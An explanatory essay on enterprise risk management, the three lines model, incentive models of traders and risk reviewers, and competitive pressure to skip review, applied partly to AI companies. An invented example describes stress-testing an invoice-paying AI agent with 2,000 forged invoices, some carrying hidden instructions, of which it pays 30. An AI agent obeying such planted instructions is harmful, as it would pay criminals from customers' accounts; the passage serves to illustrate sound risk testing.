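# Enterprise risk management and why the people who build things see it as an obstacle

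## What a risk function does and whose decisions it touches

Enterprise risk management is the practice of managing all of an organisation's important risks together, under senior management and the board, instead of leaving each department to manage its own. These risks might include bad loans and dishonest staff at a bank, or software faults and running out of money before launch at a space agency. Organisations that take the practice seriously usually employ a risk function, staff who identify, assess and challenge the risks that their colleagues take. Those colleagues often resent it. Kaplan and Mikes reported in *Risk Management* (2016) that many managers at NASA and in other enterprises regarded risk management as the "business prevention department".

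The managers who talk this way belong to the line, meaning the managers and staff who run the productive activity and answer for its results. Trading desks, the engineering team on a Mars mission and the group that trains a new AI model are all part of the line. Line staff propose things, and the risk function asks what could go wrong with them. The risk function's power varies greatly between organisations, and job titles are a poor guide to it.

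### Where the practice came from

Companies bought insurance and capped their loans long before the term "enterprise risk management" was in use. Kaplan and Mikes attribute its current prominence to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the failures of large financial companies in 2007-2008, after which legislators and regulators required companies to give it a larger role.

Two documents supply most of the vocabulary. One is a framework that COSO, a private American body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, published in 2004 and rewrote in 2017. In the rewritten version, *Enterprise Risk Management*, COSO tries to correct a misconception by stating that enterprise risk management "is not a function or department" but the culture, capabilities and practices that an organisation applies when it sets and carries out its strategy. By that definition everybody does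 it, but a product manager who complains about "risk management" nearly always means the department.

The other document is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines risk as "effect of uncertainty on objectives", wording that the European Union's railway agency reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk*. The effect can be positive, negative or both, so a company that misses a good opportunity has suffered from risk as much as one that loses money on a bad bet. The current text dates from 2018, and the third edition of *Risk management* was still a committee draft in March 2026.

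Enterprise risk management also created a new executive, the chief risk officer, who heads the risk function. According to *Enterprise risk management* (Jabbour, Cullen and Crawford, 2025), leading financial firms were among the first to adopt the practice, and it spread further after 2008 because it signalled good governance. Some chief risk officers also gained authority. An Economist Intelligence Unit survey, reported in *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities*, found a 9% increase since the start of the financial crisis in respondents who said chief risk officers could curtail a transaction on their own authority.

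A chief risk officer judges proposals against the organisation's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets expectations for bank supervisors, separates appetite from capacity in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Capacity is the most risk a bank could carry before breaching its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. Appetite is the part of that capacity the bank chooses to use. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to draft a written statement of risk appetite for the board to approve, then turn it into limits for each business.

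Outside finance, the risk appetite statement is often less numerical. Hydro One, an Ontario electricity company, rates its risk appetite from 1 to 5 for each of eight objectives, including safety, revenue growth and technical innovation. A 5 means managers will choose the highest-return option and accept that it may fail, while a 1 means they always take the lower-risk option and never trade the objective away for another.

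### The three lines model

Most large organisations use the three lines model to describe who does what in managing risk. The first line is line management, which owns the risks it takes and has to manage them. The second line, which includes the risk function, supplies expertise and challenges line management's judgement. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether risk management and controls work. The board sits above all three lines and sets the risk appetite.

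Nobody is sure who invented the scheme. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and finds the first explicit mentions in 2003. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*. Its second line included financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance.

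In 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped the word "defense" from its name. The IIA (2020) explained that risk-based decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. It now treats the lines as roles rather than boxes on an organization chart, so one team, or even one person, may have duties in both the first and second lines. It also describes second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, as the law requires in some regulated financial institutions, is still a manager, and only internal audit counts as independent.

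Jabbour and colleagues observe that the risk function, as the second line, makes no strategic or operational decisions and owns no risks. But the survey of chief risk officers suggests that some companies let it veto business, and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory it influences whether a new project goes ahead. The word "challenge" in the model can mean anything from a memo to a refusal that stops work.

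The IIA published a further update to its Three Lines Model statement on 8 July 2026, among its *Statements of Position* (2026), mainly for boards. Mims notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that it keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination. Norman Marks, a governance commentator who had criticised the original, prefers the new description of the second line, which drops the idea that risk staff "oversee" the line. But in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, he finds the category so broad that a finance department would fit it, and he asks which board or executive decision the model would change. His question is fair, because a product manager cannot learn from any version whether the risk function can block her launch.

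The model is clearly popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which the figure was 88%. But these are auditors' answers about a model that their own professional body promotes, and organisations can easily adopt it on paper. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

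### Productive assets and the power of the line

An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but not who holds the productive assets, which are the things the line needs to produce anything. In a bank the main one is capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses and so determines how much the bank can lend or trade. A space laboratory needs its engineers, its test facilities, the spacecraft, and the time and money left before launch. An AI company needs computing power, the model weights (the numbers a model has learned in training, without which there is no model) and release channels such as an app or a programming interface for customers.

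First-line managers usually direct resources from day to day. The IIA's 2020 text gives them the "application of resources", while the second line provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The first line can therefore start work before anyone has reviewed it. By the time a proposal reaches the risk function, the team may have spent half its budget and promised a customer a date, so a refusal would mean writing off the money and breaking the promise. Kaplan and Mikes also describe how managers tend to increase their commitment to the original plan when events begin to go wrong, which makes this worse.

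The risk function often has to borrow what it needs from the line, which generally has the resources. COSO remarks that every risk "could be considered a request for resources". Testing a model for dangerous behaviour uses the same processors as training the next one, and an extra test of a spacecraft part uses the same engineers and weeks as building the spacecraft. Gentry Lee, the engineer who set up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's risk reviews, believed he would never have received the authority or means to do so if several NASA missions had not first ended in catastrophe.

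The people who control the assets also hold the information about them. Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines model, including that risk staff may not realise they see only what line management chooses to show them. A chief risk officer who sits beside the chief executive but has no access to the trading system or the model can have less influence than a junior engineer who controls the release.

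### One proposal, from description to final decision

In this invented example, an AI company's product team wants to release an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent will read a small firm's invoices and pay them from the firm's bank account. The launch is ten weeks away. The review roughly follows the order of the process in ISO's *Risk management* (2018): settle the scope and the criteria, identify and analyse the risks, evaluate them, treat them, and keep watching.

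The team begins by describing what the proposed agent does, who will use it, and which accounts and files it can reach. This takes two engineers a week. It also leaves the team less free to change the design later, because a change may reopen the review. But the team has the most influence over the result when it writes the description. If it forgets to mention that the agent can add new payees, nobody will test what happens when the agent does so.

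Risk staff and engineers then list what could go wrong. The agent might pay the same bill twice, or a criminal might send it a forged invoice or one with hidden instructions. To find out how often the agent pays forged invoices, they feed it 2,000 of them, and it pays 30. The tests take three weeks and use computing time that the team had reserved for improving the product.

Whether 30 in 2,000 is too many depends on the risk appetite. Suppose the board uses Hydro One's scale and has chosen 4 for technical innovation and 2 for customers. The 4 favours the launch, but the 2 means accepting a risk only if it is essential and the possible failure is limited. The board never mentioned forged invoices, so somebody has to interpret the ratings, and the argument about that takes another week. The line also loses freedom in a less obvious way, because the team now has to show that the product meets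 a standard somebody else wrote, when it had come to argue that the product is good.

The team loses only the time and computing power already spent if the chief risk officer approves, but with a refusal it also loses the launch and perhaps most of the work. In this case the officer approves with conditions: a person at the customer's firm must confirm every payment to a new payee, no payment may exceed £1,000, and only 200 firms may use the agent in the first month. The engineers need two weeks to build the confirmation step and the cap, and the company gives up most of the first month's revenue.

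The head of product objects that customers are buying the agent so they don't have to confirm payments. She appeals to the chief executive, and the chief risk officer, who has a reporting line to the board, asks its risk committee for a view. This takes two more weeks and tries the patience of senior people whose goodwill the head of product may need in another dispute later in the year. The chief executive keeps the confirmation step and raises the cap to £5,000. The head of product could also have looked for risk to cut elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board expects a bank to be able to raise one business's limit, for instance by reducing risk in another, as long as the bank as a whole stays within its risk appetite.

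The description, testing, interpretation, conditions and appeal take nine weeks in total, though the team could have spent part of that time finishing the product. Monitoring after the launch will take more of the team's time.

### Wrong approval and wrong refusal

The final decision can be wrong in two ways. The company may approve a proposal it should have stopped, so the agent goes out and criminals drain forty customers' accounts. Or it may refuse a proposal that should have gone ahead, and customers keep paying invoices by hand when the agent would have worked. An unnecessary condition is a milder form of the second mistake.

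Even a competent risk function can earn the name of prevention department. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the line makes 100 proposals a year, of which 10 are harmful and 90 are sound. The risk function stops 8 of the harmful ones and mistakenly stops 9 of the sound ones, or one in ten. It has prevented four-fifths of the harm, but more than half of its 17 refusals were wrong.

If a second, equally accurate reviewer judges independently and a proposal needs both approvals, harmful releases fall from 2 a year to 0.4 on average, while wrong refusals rise from 9 to about 17. The second reviewer stops 1.6 more harmful proposals a year but also 8.1 more sound ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful release does the company more than about five times as much damage as stopping a sound proposal. It probably isn't worthwhile for an agent that books meeting rooms. It might be for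 one that can empty a bank account, provided the new reviewer really is independent. If both reviewers work from the same incomplete description, the second adds delay but little protection.

A well-designed risk function has to limit both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Making reviewers stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so limiting both takes better evidence about each proposal.

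Which mistake is more worrying depends partly on who makes the proposals. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people underestimate their own creativity, so they would never begin if they didn't also underestimate the difficulties. This idea, which he called the "Hiding Hand", is the most respectable version of the line managers' complaint. Kaplan and Mikes answer that Hirschman had studied timid public officials, whereas Lee was dealing with engineers who had graduated at the top of their class and were used to being right. Both observations can be true, and a review that suits the engineers would discourage the officials.

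Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which mistake a company has made, if any. When trial evidence linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, Merck withdrew it. Pfizer sold a very similar drug, Celebrex, and faced similarly ambiguous evidence, by Kaplan and Mikes's account, but kept it on sale with a prominent warning. The American regulator later judged that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck declined to bring it back. Companies don't keep much of a tally, either. Kaplan and Mikes point out that surveys of risk management record departments, committees and tools, but not how often risk staff stopped a high-risk project.

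## Unequal rewards: why the two sides judge the same proposal differently

Suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $50 million. On average it gains $4 million, so a company that can survive the loss should usually accept it. The project lead earns a bonus if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so she wants it approved. The reviewer gains nothing if it succeeds, but if it fails his superiors will ask why he let it through, so he rejects it.

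If the possible loss rises to 200, the average result falls to a loss of 11, and the company should turn the proposal down. But the lead's 90% chance of a bonus and the reviewer's 10% chance of taking the blame haven't changed, so she still wants it and he still refuses. A chief executive who hears only that the lead is for it and the reviewer is against it can't tell which of the two proposals they are judging, even if both are sincere.

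One remedy is to make each person's pay depend on what the proposal is worth to the company, losses included. Some companies attempt this by deferring bonuses or clawing them back. Kishore (2018), in *Why Risk Managers?*, gives a reason pay alone is an expensive solution. A trader or loan officer has to choose an investment and then work to make it succeed. The bank can't see how hard she works, so the cheapest way to get effort from her is to pay her only for the best outcome. That pay also encourages her to choose investments that are more likely to produce the best outcome, even if they are also more likely to end in disaster. The bank could improve her choices by rewarding middling results too, but it would then have to pay her more in total for the same effort.

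Kishore proposes splitting the job. The trader keeps her steep bonus and does the work, while a risk manager with a veto controls the choice. The manager does none of the work afterwards, so he needs no such bonus. The bank gains as long as his salary is less than the split saves.

Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, argue that government agencies employ biased staff because such staff shirk less, and that agencies choose more extreme staff when review can correct their decisions. If companies behave the same way, the disagreement is partly deliberate, a strong risk function will tend to face aggressive business units, and friction between them needn't mean that either is doing its job badly.

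### A trader, a risk manager and two assets

Whether the split works depends on how the trader reacts to the risk manager. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) built a small model in *Financial Risk Management* to find out when the trader chooses well and when she ignores the risk manager.

The model has two assets, one riskier than the other, and two equally likely states of the world. Each asset makes a profit in one state and a loss in the other. In an invented example, the risky asset gains 80 or loses 70, and the safer one gains 40 or loses 30. Before any news arrives, each has an expected profit of 5.

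First, everyone sees a signal about the coming state, which is right with probability m, where m is more than a half. The trader then proposes one of the assets. Next, the risk manager learns the cost of capital, which represents what the firm could have earned by investing elsewhere, and approves or refuses the proposal. Finally, the state becomes known and both collect their pay.

The trader's reward, g, rises with the profit and is zero after a loss, however large. With a bonus of 10%, she gets 8 if the risky asset succeeds and 4 if the safer one does. The risk manager's reward, h, is also zero after a loss. He approves the proposal if his expected reward exceeds the cost of capital.

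When the signal favours the risky asset, the trader and the firm want the same thing. The test comes when it favours the safer one. If m is 0.6, the safer asset is then worth 12 on average, while the risky one loses 10. The trader follows the signal if

m × F(m × h(safer)) × g(safer) > (1 − m) × F((1 − m) × h(risky)) × g(risky)

The left side is what she expects to earn by proposing the safer asset. The asset succeeds with probability m, and g(safer) is her reward if it does. The risk manager expects a reward of m × h(safer), so he approves whenever the cost of capital is lower than that. The term with F is the probability that he approves. The right side is the same calculation for the risky asset, which now succeeds only if the signal is wrong, with probability 1 − m.

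Suppose the risk manager earns 1 when either asset succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. He approves the safer asset 60% of the time and the risky one 40% of the time. The trader can expect 0.6 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.44 from the safer asset and 0.4 × 0.4 × 8 = 1.28 from the risky one, so she proposes the safer one. If every proposal went through, she would expect 2.4 from the safer asset and 3.2 from the risky one, so she would propose the risky one, which loses the firm money.

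With uniform costs and equal reviewer pay for both assets, the condition shrinks to

(m / (1 − m))² > g(risky) / g(safer)

The right side is the ratio of the trader's two possible rewards, which is 2 in the example. The left side is the highest ratio at which she still follows the signal. The risk manager's role makes the left side a square, because the chance of failure affects his odds of approving as well as her odds of a bonus.

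| Highest reward ratio at which the trader follows the signal | m = 0.6 | m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal goes through | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Reviewer earns the same from both assets | 2.25 | 5.44 |
| Reviewer earns twice as much from the risky asset | 1.125 | 2.72 |

When the signal's accuracy improves from 60% to 70%, the trader can face more than twice the temptation and still choose well.

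The last row is more worrying because, at m = 0.6, a reviewer who earns twice as much from the risky asset leaves the firm with worse proposals than it would get with no reviewer. He approves the risky asset 80% of the time and the safer one only 60% of the time, so the trader has an extra reason to propose the wrong one.

In this model, the risk manager does much of his good by deterring bad proposals. The trader expects him to be stricter about the risky asset, so she doesn't propose it. A company that counted only his refusals would miss this effect and might conclude that it was paying him to turn down good proposals.

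### Pay, capital charges and promised jobs

Landier and colleagues present their results as four propositions. The first is that the trader follows the signal if the condition above holds, and otherwise proposes the risky asset regardless of the signal.

The second lists three changes that make the condition harder to meet. The first is steeper pay for the trader. If the bonus for a successful risky asset rises from 8 to 10 while the bonus for the safer one stays at 4, she expects 1.6 from the risky asset and 1.44 from the safer one, so she stops following the signal. Steeper pay for the reviewer has a similar effect, as the table shows. The third change is a riskier asset. If the risky asset gains 100 or loses 90, instead of gaining 80 or losing 70, it is still worth 5 before any news, but a 10% bonus now pays her 10 if it succeeds, and she bears none of the extra loss. She then stops following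 the risk manager's signal, even though the pay scheme and his independence haven't changed.

An annual review of bonus plans is therefore a weak protection. A firm could approve a plan while a business line takes modest risks, then find that the plan fails once a new product widens the range of outcomes.

The firm can correct this by adding a surcharge to the cost of capital whenever the proposed asset goes against the signal. In the example, a surcharge of 0.05 cuts the riskier asset's chance of approval from 40% to 35%. The trader then expects 1.4 from it, less than the 1.44 she expects from the safer one. Landier and colleagues prove in their third proposition that a large enough surcharge works whatever the other numbers are.

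Landier and colleagues suggest basing the surcharge on the extra return that markets demand for holding a risky asset, but they warn that this fails when market prices make risk look abnormally cheap, or when the signal itself is poor. A bank can also neglect to charge. The Swiss bank UBS admitted in 2008 that it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for how they used it. Stulz (2016), in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks*, explains that if executives don't have to count the cost of their risks to the bank as a whole, risk managers carry the whole burden of limiting them. The business lines then have no reason of their own to hold back, so every dispute becomes an argument about a limit.

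The fourth proposition concerns side payments, which needn't be cash. A trader can hint that the risk manager would do well in a front-office job, on the business side, where the pay is better. In the original example, promising him a reward worth 0.6 if he approves the risky asset is enough to make him do so, whatever the cost of capital. The firm expects to lose 10 on that asset, but the trader expects to gain 2.6 even after paying the reward, compared with 1.44 from the safer asset.

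Landier and colleagues show that deals in which the trader buys the risk manager's approval become more tempting as the gap widens between what the two earn from the risky asset. A firm that wants an independent risk manager should give him little of the upside, but doing so widens the gap and lets the trader gain more by buying his approval.

Their example of collusion comes from Société Générale, the French bank where the trader Jérôme Kerviel lost about €5 billion. The bank's internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the middle office, which processes and checks trades. This shows that control staff can help a trader, though it doesn't establish that a promised career was the reason.

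A separate reporting line does not prevent this kind of influence. Stulz notes that a risk manager may report to someone outside the business he monitors and still hope to work there one day. The business may also have a say in his performance review. Stulz thinks this can be useful where the business takes risk seriously, because it gives the risk manager a reason to help colleagues reach their goals within the limits. A business that doesn't take risk seriously can punish him for being uncooperative.

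### When the reviewer refuses too much

Landier and colleagues assume that the trader is biased and ask how well the risk manager corrects that bias. Unlike the risk manager in the opening example, theirs shares in successes and isn't blamed for failures. He turns proposals down only because the capital might earn more elsewhere.

If the reviewer's reward for a success is cut from 1 to 0.1 for both assets, his approvals of the safer asset fall from 60% to 6%, and of the risky one from 40% to 4%. The trader's choice doesn't change, because her chances of approval have fallen in the same proportion for both assets. By the model's test, which is whether she picks the right asset, this reviewer is as good as the first. But he now refuses 94 out of 100 well-chosen proposals, and would refuse every proposal if his reward were zero. Some refusals will be right, since capital has other uses, but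 a firm that made money from the assets would earn noticeably less from them.

Blaming the risk manager for failures makes the problem worse. If his reward is 1 again but he also loses 1 whenever something he approved fails, then with m at 0.6 he expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from approving the safer asset. He therefore approves it 20% of the time, a third as often as before, and never approves the risky one against the signal. As a result, the trader behaves impeccably, but the firm loses business. If the penalty rises to 1.5, the risk manager refuses everything.

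This is the line's complaint in its strongest form, and Stulz accepts part of it. He writes that risk managers can stop employees from doing things that would make the firm more valuable, and that a bad outcome isn't evidence of bad management, because a bank that takes sensible risks will sometimes lose. A reviewer who approves ten proposals like the first one in this section should expect one to fail and the company to be 40 better off overall. If his superiors remember only the failure, they teach him to refuse the next ten. Nobody will ask him about the 40 the company then misses, because nobody sees the profits that refused projects would have made.

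A flat salary doesn't solve this. Kishore considers a risk manager who cares about his reputation and fears losing some of it more than he values gaining the same amount. If he recommends a safe project, his chief executive learns nothing about his judgement from the outcome, whereas a risky project may expose him as incompetent. On a fixed wage, he will therefore always recommend the safe one. So equal pay for both assets, which made the reviewer independent in the trading model, can make him useless as a judge of risky proposals. Kishore concludes that the bank has to tie the manager's pay partly to results, and that he will still lean towards safety.

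The chief executive knows that the reviewer leans towards caution and allows for it. In one of Kishore's numerical examples, the bank should take a risky project whenever its chance of being good exceeds about 11%. A risk-averse reviewer demands better odds, and under some conditions the chief executive does best to overrule some of his safe recommendations at random. She does so more often when good risky projects are especially profitable. Kishore suggests that this may be why banks' chief executives ignored their risk managers before 2007. That explanation assumes the executives were calculating sensibly, but overconfidence would have looked the same from outside.

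If Kishore is right, a reviewer who refuses too many projects stops some good ones and also makes his correct refusals less useful, because the executive can't tell them from the mistaken ones.

Fear for a career can also push a reviewer towards silence. Kishore describes a bank with two risk managers and a chief executive so optimistic that she will drop a risky investment only if both warn her. She may have good information of her own, and will fire anyone whose warning contradicts it, so each manager has a reason to keep quiet unless he expects the other to speak. The same person might therefore refuse small proposals when that is safe, but say nothing about a strategy that everyone above him is proud of.

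The line is not always the side that wants more risk. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020) describes a survey in which only 9% of managers would accept a 40% or greater chance of loss. Managers were just as cautious when the investment was only $10 million and the possible gain was $40 million, although that bet would make more than $10 million on average at a 40% chance of loss. In McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*, the chief executive of a manufacturing company complains that the heads of his business units prefer safe strategies with reachable earnings goals, even if that means slower growth.

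Rewards again explain the difference. A chief executive with twenty such investments can expect about twelve to succeed, and the board will judge her on the total. A manager with only one has a 40% chance of being judged on a failure. Traders and business-unit heads both belong to the line, but a trader keeps her salary after a loss, while a unit head may lose his next promotion. This evidence comes from survey answers and executives' anecdotes, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. It does show that whether the line takes too much risk depends on the pay scheme, so a company should examine its own before assuming that the line does.

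A strict reviewer would further discourage such managers, like the timid officials Hirschman studied. Refusals can also demotivate the people who have to carry out the projects that are approved. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, which sets out the fuller model behind their trading example, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar find that disagreement between the person who chooses a project and the person who carries it out improves the use of information but weakens the second person's motivation. They conclude that disagreement is most worthwhile when information is useful and uncertainty is high. That favours tougher review for unfamiliar and dangerous proposals than for routine ones.

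### Which assumptions carry over to AI companies

Kishore thinks his argument applies mainly to finance. A trader's risks can change within days and no contract can describe them in advance, whereas a factory's risks stay about the same once it is built. An AI company is more like a trading firm than a factory. Its staff can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or release it to new customers within weeks, and no bonus contract could anticipate each change.

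The assumption that the line loses nothing from failure fits AI companies less well. Many of their employees hold shares or options, so a failed release can cost them money they already have, while a trader only misses a bonus. But shares can't fall below zero. If a company worth 60 accepts the proposal with a 10% chance of losing 200, its owners can lose only 60, so they gain 3 on average (nine-tenths of 10, less one-tenth of 60). Everyone taken together still loses 11 on average. If the proposal fails, customers and strangers bear the other 140, unless a court or an insurer makes somebody else pay.

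A safety tester who owns shares also has something to gain from a good release, which should make him less inclined to refuse everything. The effect is tiny for a minor feature, which won't move the share price, but it could be large for a flagship model. In that case he becomes more like the reviewer who earns twice as much from the risky asset. His shares are therefore most likely to compromise him on the decisions where the company most needs his independence. A tester who hopes to join the team that trains the next model has the same problem even if he owns no shares.

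The trading model also depends on a public signal of known accuracy. A bank can estimate how accurate its signals are from years of prices and defaults. An AI company that tests a new model for a danger nobody has yet seen has much less data, and the line may have produced some of the test results itself. If the signal is right only 55% of the time, the highest reward ratio at which the trader still follows it falls to about 1.5, even with an equally paid reviewer. A modest bonus for launching could then outweigh the evidence.

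The surcharge is harder to apply at an AI company. The company can price computing time, and could charge a team more of it for a project with worrying test results. But there is no market price for the chance that a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, so the company would have to choose the number itself, and the people who want the launch would have a say in it.

Losses to outsiders also undermine both models' assumption that the firm wants the right decision and only has to get its staff to make it. *Incentive Compensation for Risk Managers when Effort is Unobservable* (Kupiec, 2013) studies a lender whose deposits a public scheme insures at a subsidised price. Careful risk management reduces the value of that subsidy, so the lender may stop offering its risk managers any incentive pay. AI companies have no deposit insurance, but the same reasoning applies wherever somebody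 else covers part of the loss. Such a company could align its engineers and reviewers perfectly with its own interests and still release the model with the average loss of 11.

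## Delay: why review costs more when rivals are close

A company may skip review even if it has set everyone's pay perfectly and would bear every loss itself, because a rival can take the business while the review is under way. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models firms in this position. It treats risk management as gathering information, with the time this takes as the main drawback. In the model, dropping review can be the best choice for each firm's owners and lenders and still leave every firm poorer than if all of them had kept it.

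### A race for one opportunity

An opportunity, such as a gap between the prices of two similar assets, appears in a market. Many firms are looking for it, and each finds it at a random moment. Firms can make only a limited number of trades on it before it disappears.

A trade's profit has two parts: π, which is the same for every firm, and a part that depends on how well the trade fits the risks the firm already carries. A bank that owns too many mortgages could seriously harm itself by buying more, while another bank could buy the same ones safely. The fit is good with probability ρ. If it is bad, the firm loses money on the trade despite π. The gains from good fits and the losses from bad ones cancel out on average, so a firm that trades without checking expects to make π.

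A firm can check the fit, but that takes a fixed time, ι. It has to decide before the search begins whether to check every trade or none, because it needs the staff, data and procedures in place by then. Bouvard and Lee call a firm that checks "deliberate" and one that doesn't "hasty".

If T is how long the opportunity lasts and λ is the average time a firm takes to find it, the firms expect to earn

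hasty: (1 − e^(−T/λ)) × π

deliberate: (1 − e^(−(T − ι)/λ)) × ρ × (π + α)

where α is the extra profit from a good fit. The first bracket in each line is the probability of being in time. A hasty firm can find the opportunity at any moment before T. A deliberate firm has to find it ι earlier, to leave time for the review, and if T is shorter than ι it can never trade at all. It then trades only when the fit is good, which is why its formula includes ρ.

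Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade earns $2 million if it fits and loses $3 million if it doesn't, and that 80% of trades fit. A hasty firm that finds the opportunity in time makes $1 million on average. A deliberate firm makes $1.6 million, because it avoids the bad trades. Firms need ten days on average to find the opportunity, and a review takes five.

| How long the opportunity lasts | Hasty firm expects | Deliberate firm expects |
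|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $0.86m | $1.24m |
| 10 days | $0.63m | $0.63m |
| 8 days | $0.55m | $0.41m |
| 5 days | $0.39m | nothing |

When the opportunity lasts 8 days instead of 20, the hasty firm loses about a third of its expected profit and the deliberate firm loses two-thirds. The deliberate firm now has only 3 days to search instead of 15, while the hasty firm still has 8. Each missed opportunity also costs the deliberate firm more, because it makes better use of the ones it catches. The review is still as accurate, but it can only improve trades the firm makes in time.

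These delays are substantial in real banks. Bouvard and Lee cite a 2012 survey of major American banks in which a standard estimate of possible losses on one typical trading portfolio took two to fifteen hours. In another survey, a comprehensive stress test, which estimates how the whole bank would fare in a crisis, took several months.

### How haste spreads from firm to firm

The firms themselves determine how long the opportunity lasts. Firms that skip review use it up faster because they trade at once and also make trades that a review would have stopped.

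Suppose there is room for half the firms in the example. If they all review, the opportunity lasts about 15 days and each firm expects to make $1 million. A single firm that skipped review would expect only $0.77 million. If they all skip review, the opportunity lasts about 7 days and each expects $0.5 million. A single firm that went back to reviewing would expect only $0.28 million. Both situations are stable because no firm gains by switching alone, even though each firm expects twice as much when they all review.

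A game with only two firms shows the same trap. This table gives one firm's payoff, and the other firm's payoffs mirror it.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 5 | 1 |
| Firm skips | 4 | 2 |

A firm that expects its rival to review should review too, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4, and one that expects its rival to skip should also skip, for 2 instead of 1. At even odds, both choices are worth 3 on average. A firm will therefore skip review if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to skip, even though both firms do best when both review. Economists call this an assurance game.

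Changing one number turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a firm that skips review while its rival reviews gets 6 instead of 4, perhaps because it wins customers who never return to the rival. Skipping is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had reviewed.

In the assurance game, a firm has no reason to skip review once it has good evidence that the other is reviewing, for instance from an inspector they both trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm with the same evidence would know that it can get 6 by skipping review. The firms therefore need somebody who can detect skipped reviews and impose a penalty of more than 1. That penalty would also work in the assurance game, where it would make reviewing the better choice whatever the rival did.

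### Booms and rare disasters

Suppose a boom adds $1 million to the profit on every trade in the earlier example. A good trade now earns $3 million and a bad one loses only $2 million, so a review saves less and arriving late costs more. If all the firms review, each expects $1.5 million. But a single firm that skips the review expects about $1.55 million, so they all skip it and each expects $1 million, the same as before the boom, when they all reviewed.

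The boom has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the firms, their review systems and the number of rivals are the same. An agreement that held in a quiet market because nobody wanted to break it could fail in a boom even if the signers' character hasn't changed.

Between the two extremes, either outcome can be stable, so the basic model can't predict which one will occur. Bouvard and Lee resolve this by giving each firm a slightly different estimate of π. All the firms then review if π is below a tipping point and skip review if it is above. The tipping point falls when competition increases or the market speeds up relative to reviews. Time pressure also makes firms respond less to how dangerous the trades are. At the limit, they drop review in every boom and bring it back in every bust, however useful it is.

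The worst losses come from trades with a small chance of disaster. An extra $1 million of profit barely reduces the value of avoiding a rare $500 million loss, but it increases what a firm loses by arriving late. A firm that would insist on review in a quiet market may therefore drop it in a boom, even though it has almost as much to lose. Bouvard and Lee show that if the possible losses are severe enough, better market conditions can leave every firm worse off.

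Bouvard and Lee see this pattern in the market for mortgage-backed securities, where the top 15 American underwriters doubled their business between 2004 and 2006. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were among the most aggressive, and both failed in 2008. But badly designed pay could explain the same behaviour, and one boom isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. In *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures*, a version of the same work, Bouvard and Lee (2019) wrote that they knew of no rigorous evidence bearing directly on the theory. Their model explains how competition could push sensible firms into skipping review, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

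### Why more capital doesn't solve the problem

Bank regulators often respond to a crisis by making banks hold more capital. This can make managers more careful, since the owners have more of their own money to lose. But a review still takes five days, and a hasty rival can take the trade before it ends. Bouvard and Lee conclude that capital rules can change how much a firm needs risk management without correcting the race that leads firms to drop it.

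A tax on each trade would make the race less attractive, but it would also stop some worthwhile trades. Slowing the whole market would help reviewers but make things somewhat worse for customers who need to buy or sell quickly. Bouvard and Lee therefore favour mandatory standards for risk management itself, so that a firm doesn't lose its place by reviewing when its rivals don't. These standards could cover the speed of risk management as well as its accuracy.

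One precedent is from 2014, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rejected the capital plans of Citibank, HSBC, RBS Citizens and Santander because of weaknesses in how the banks managed risk. A regulator that judges the process can act before a loss, but it has to know what a good process looks like, which is easier for bank lending than for a technology whose dangers are still unfamiliar.

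### What happens when building gets faster

A review can become more of an obstacle even if it takes no longer than before. If a team needs 8 weeks to build a product and 4 to review it, the review takes up a third of the 12-week schedule. If AI cuts the building time to 2 weeks, the same review takes up two-thirds of a 6-week schedule.

The temptation to skip review grows faster than review's share of the schedule. A rival that skips it can launch one and a half times as often in the slower case and three times as often in the faster one. To bring review back to a third of the schedule in the faster case, reviewers would have to finish in one week.

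AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. These figures suggest that people's time, including reviewers' time, is becoming the scarcer resource. They don't show that an 8-week project now takes 2 weeks, because writing code is only part of building a model or a product.

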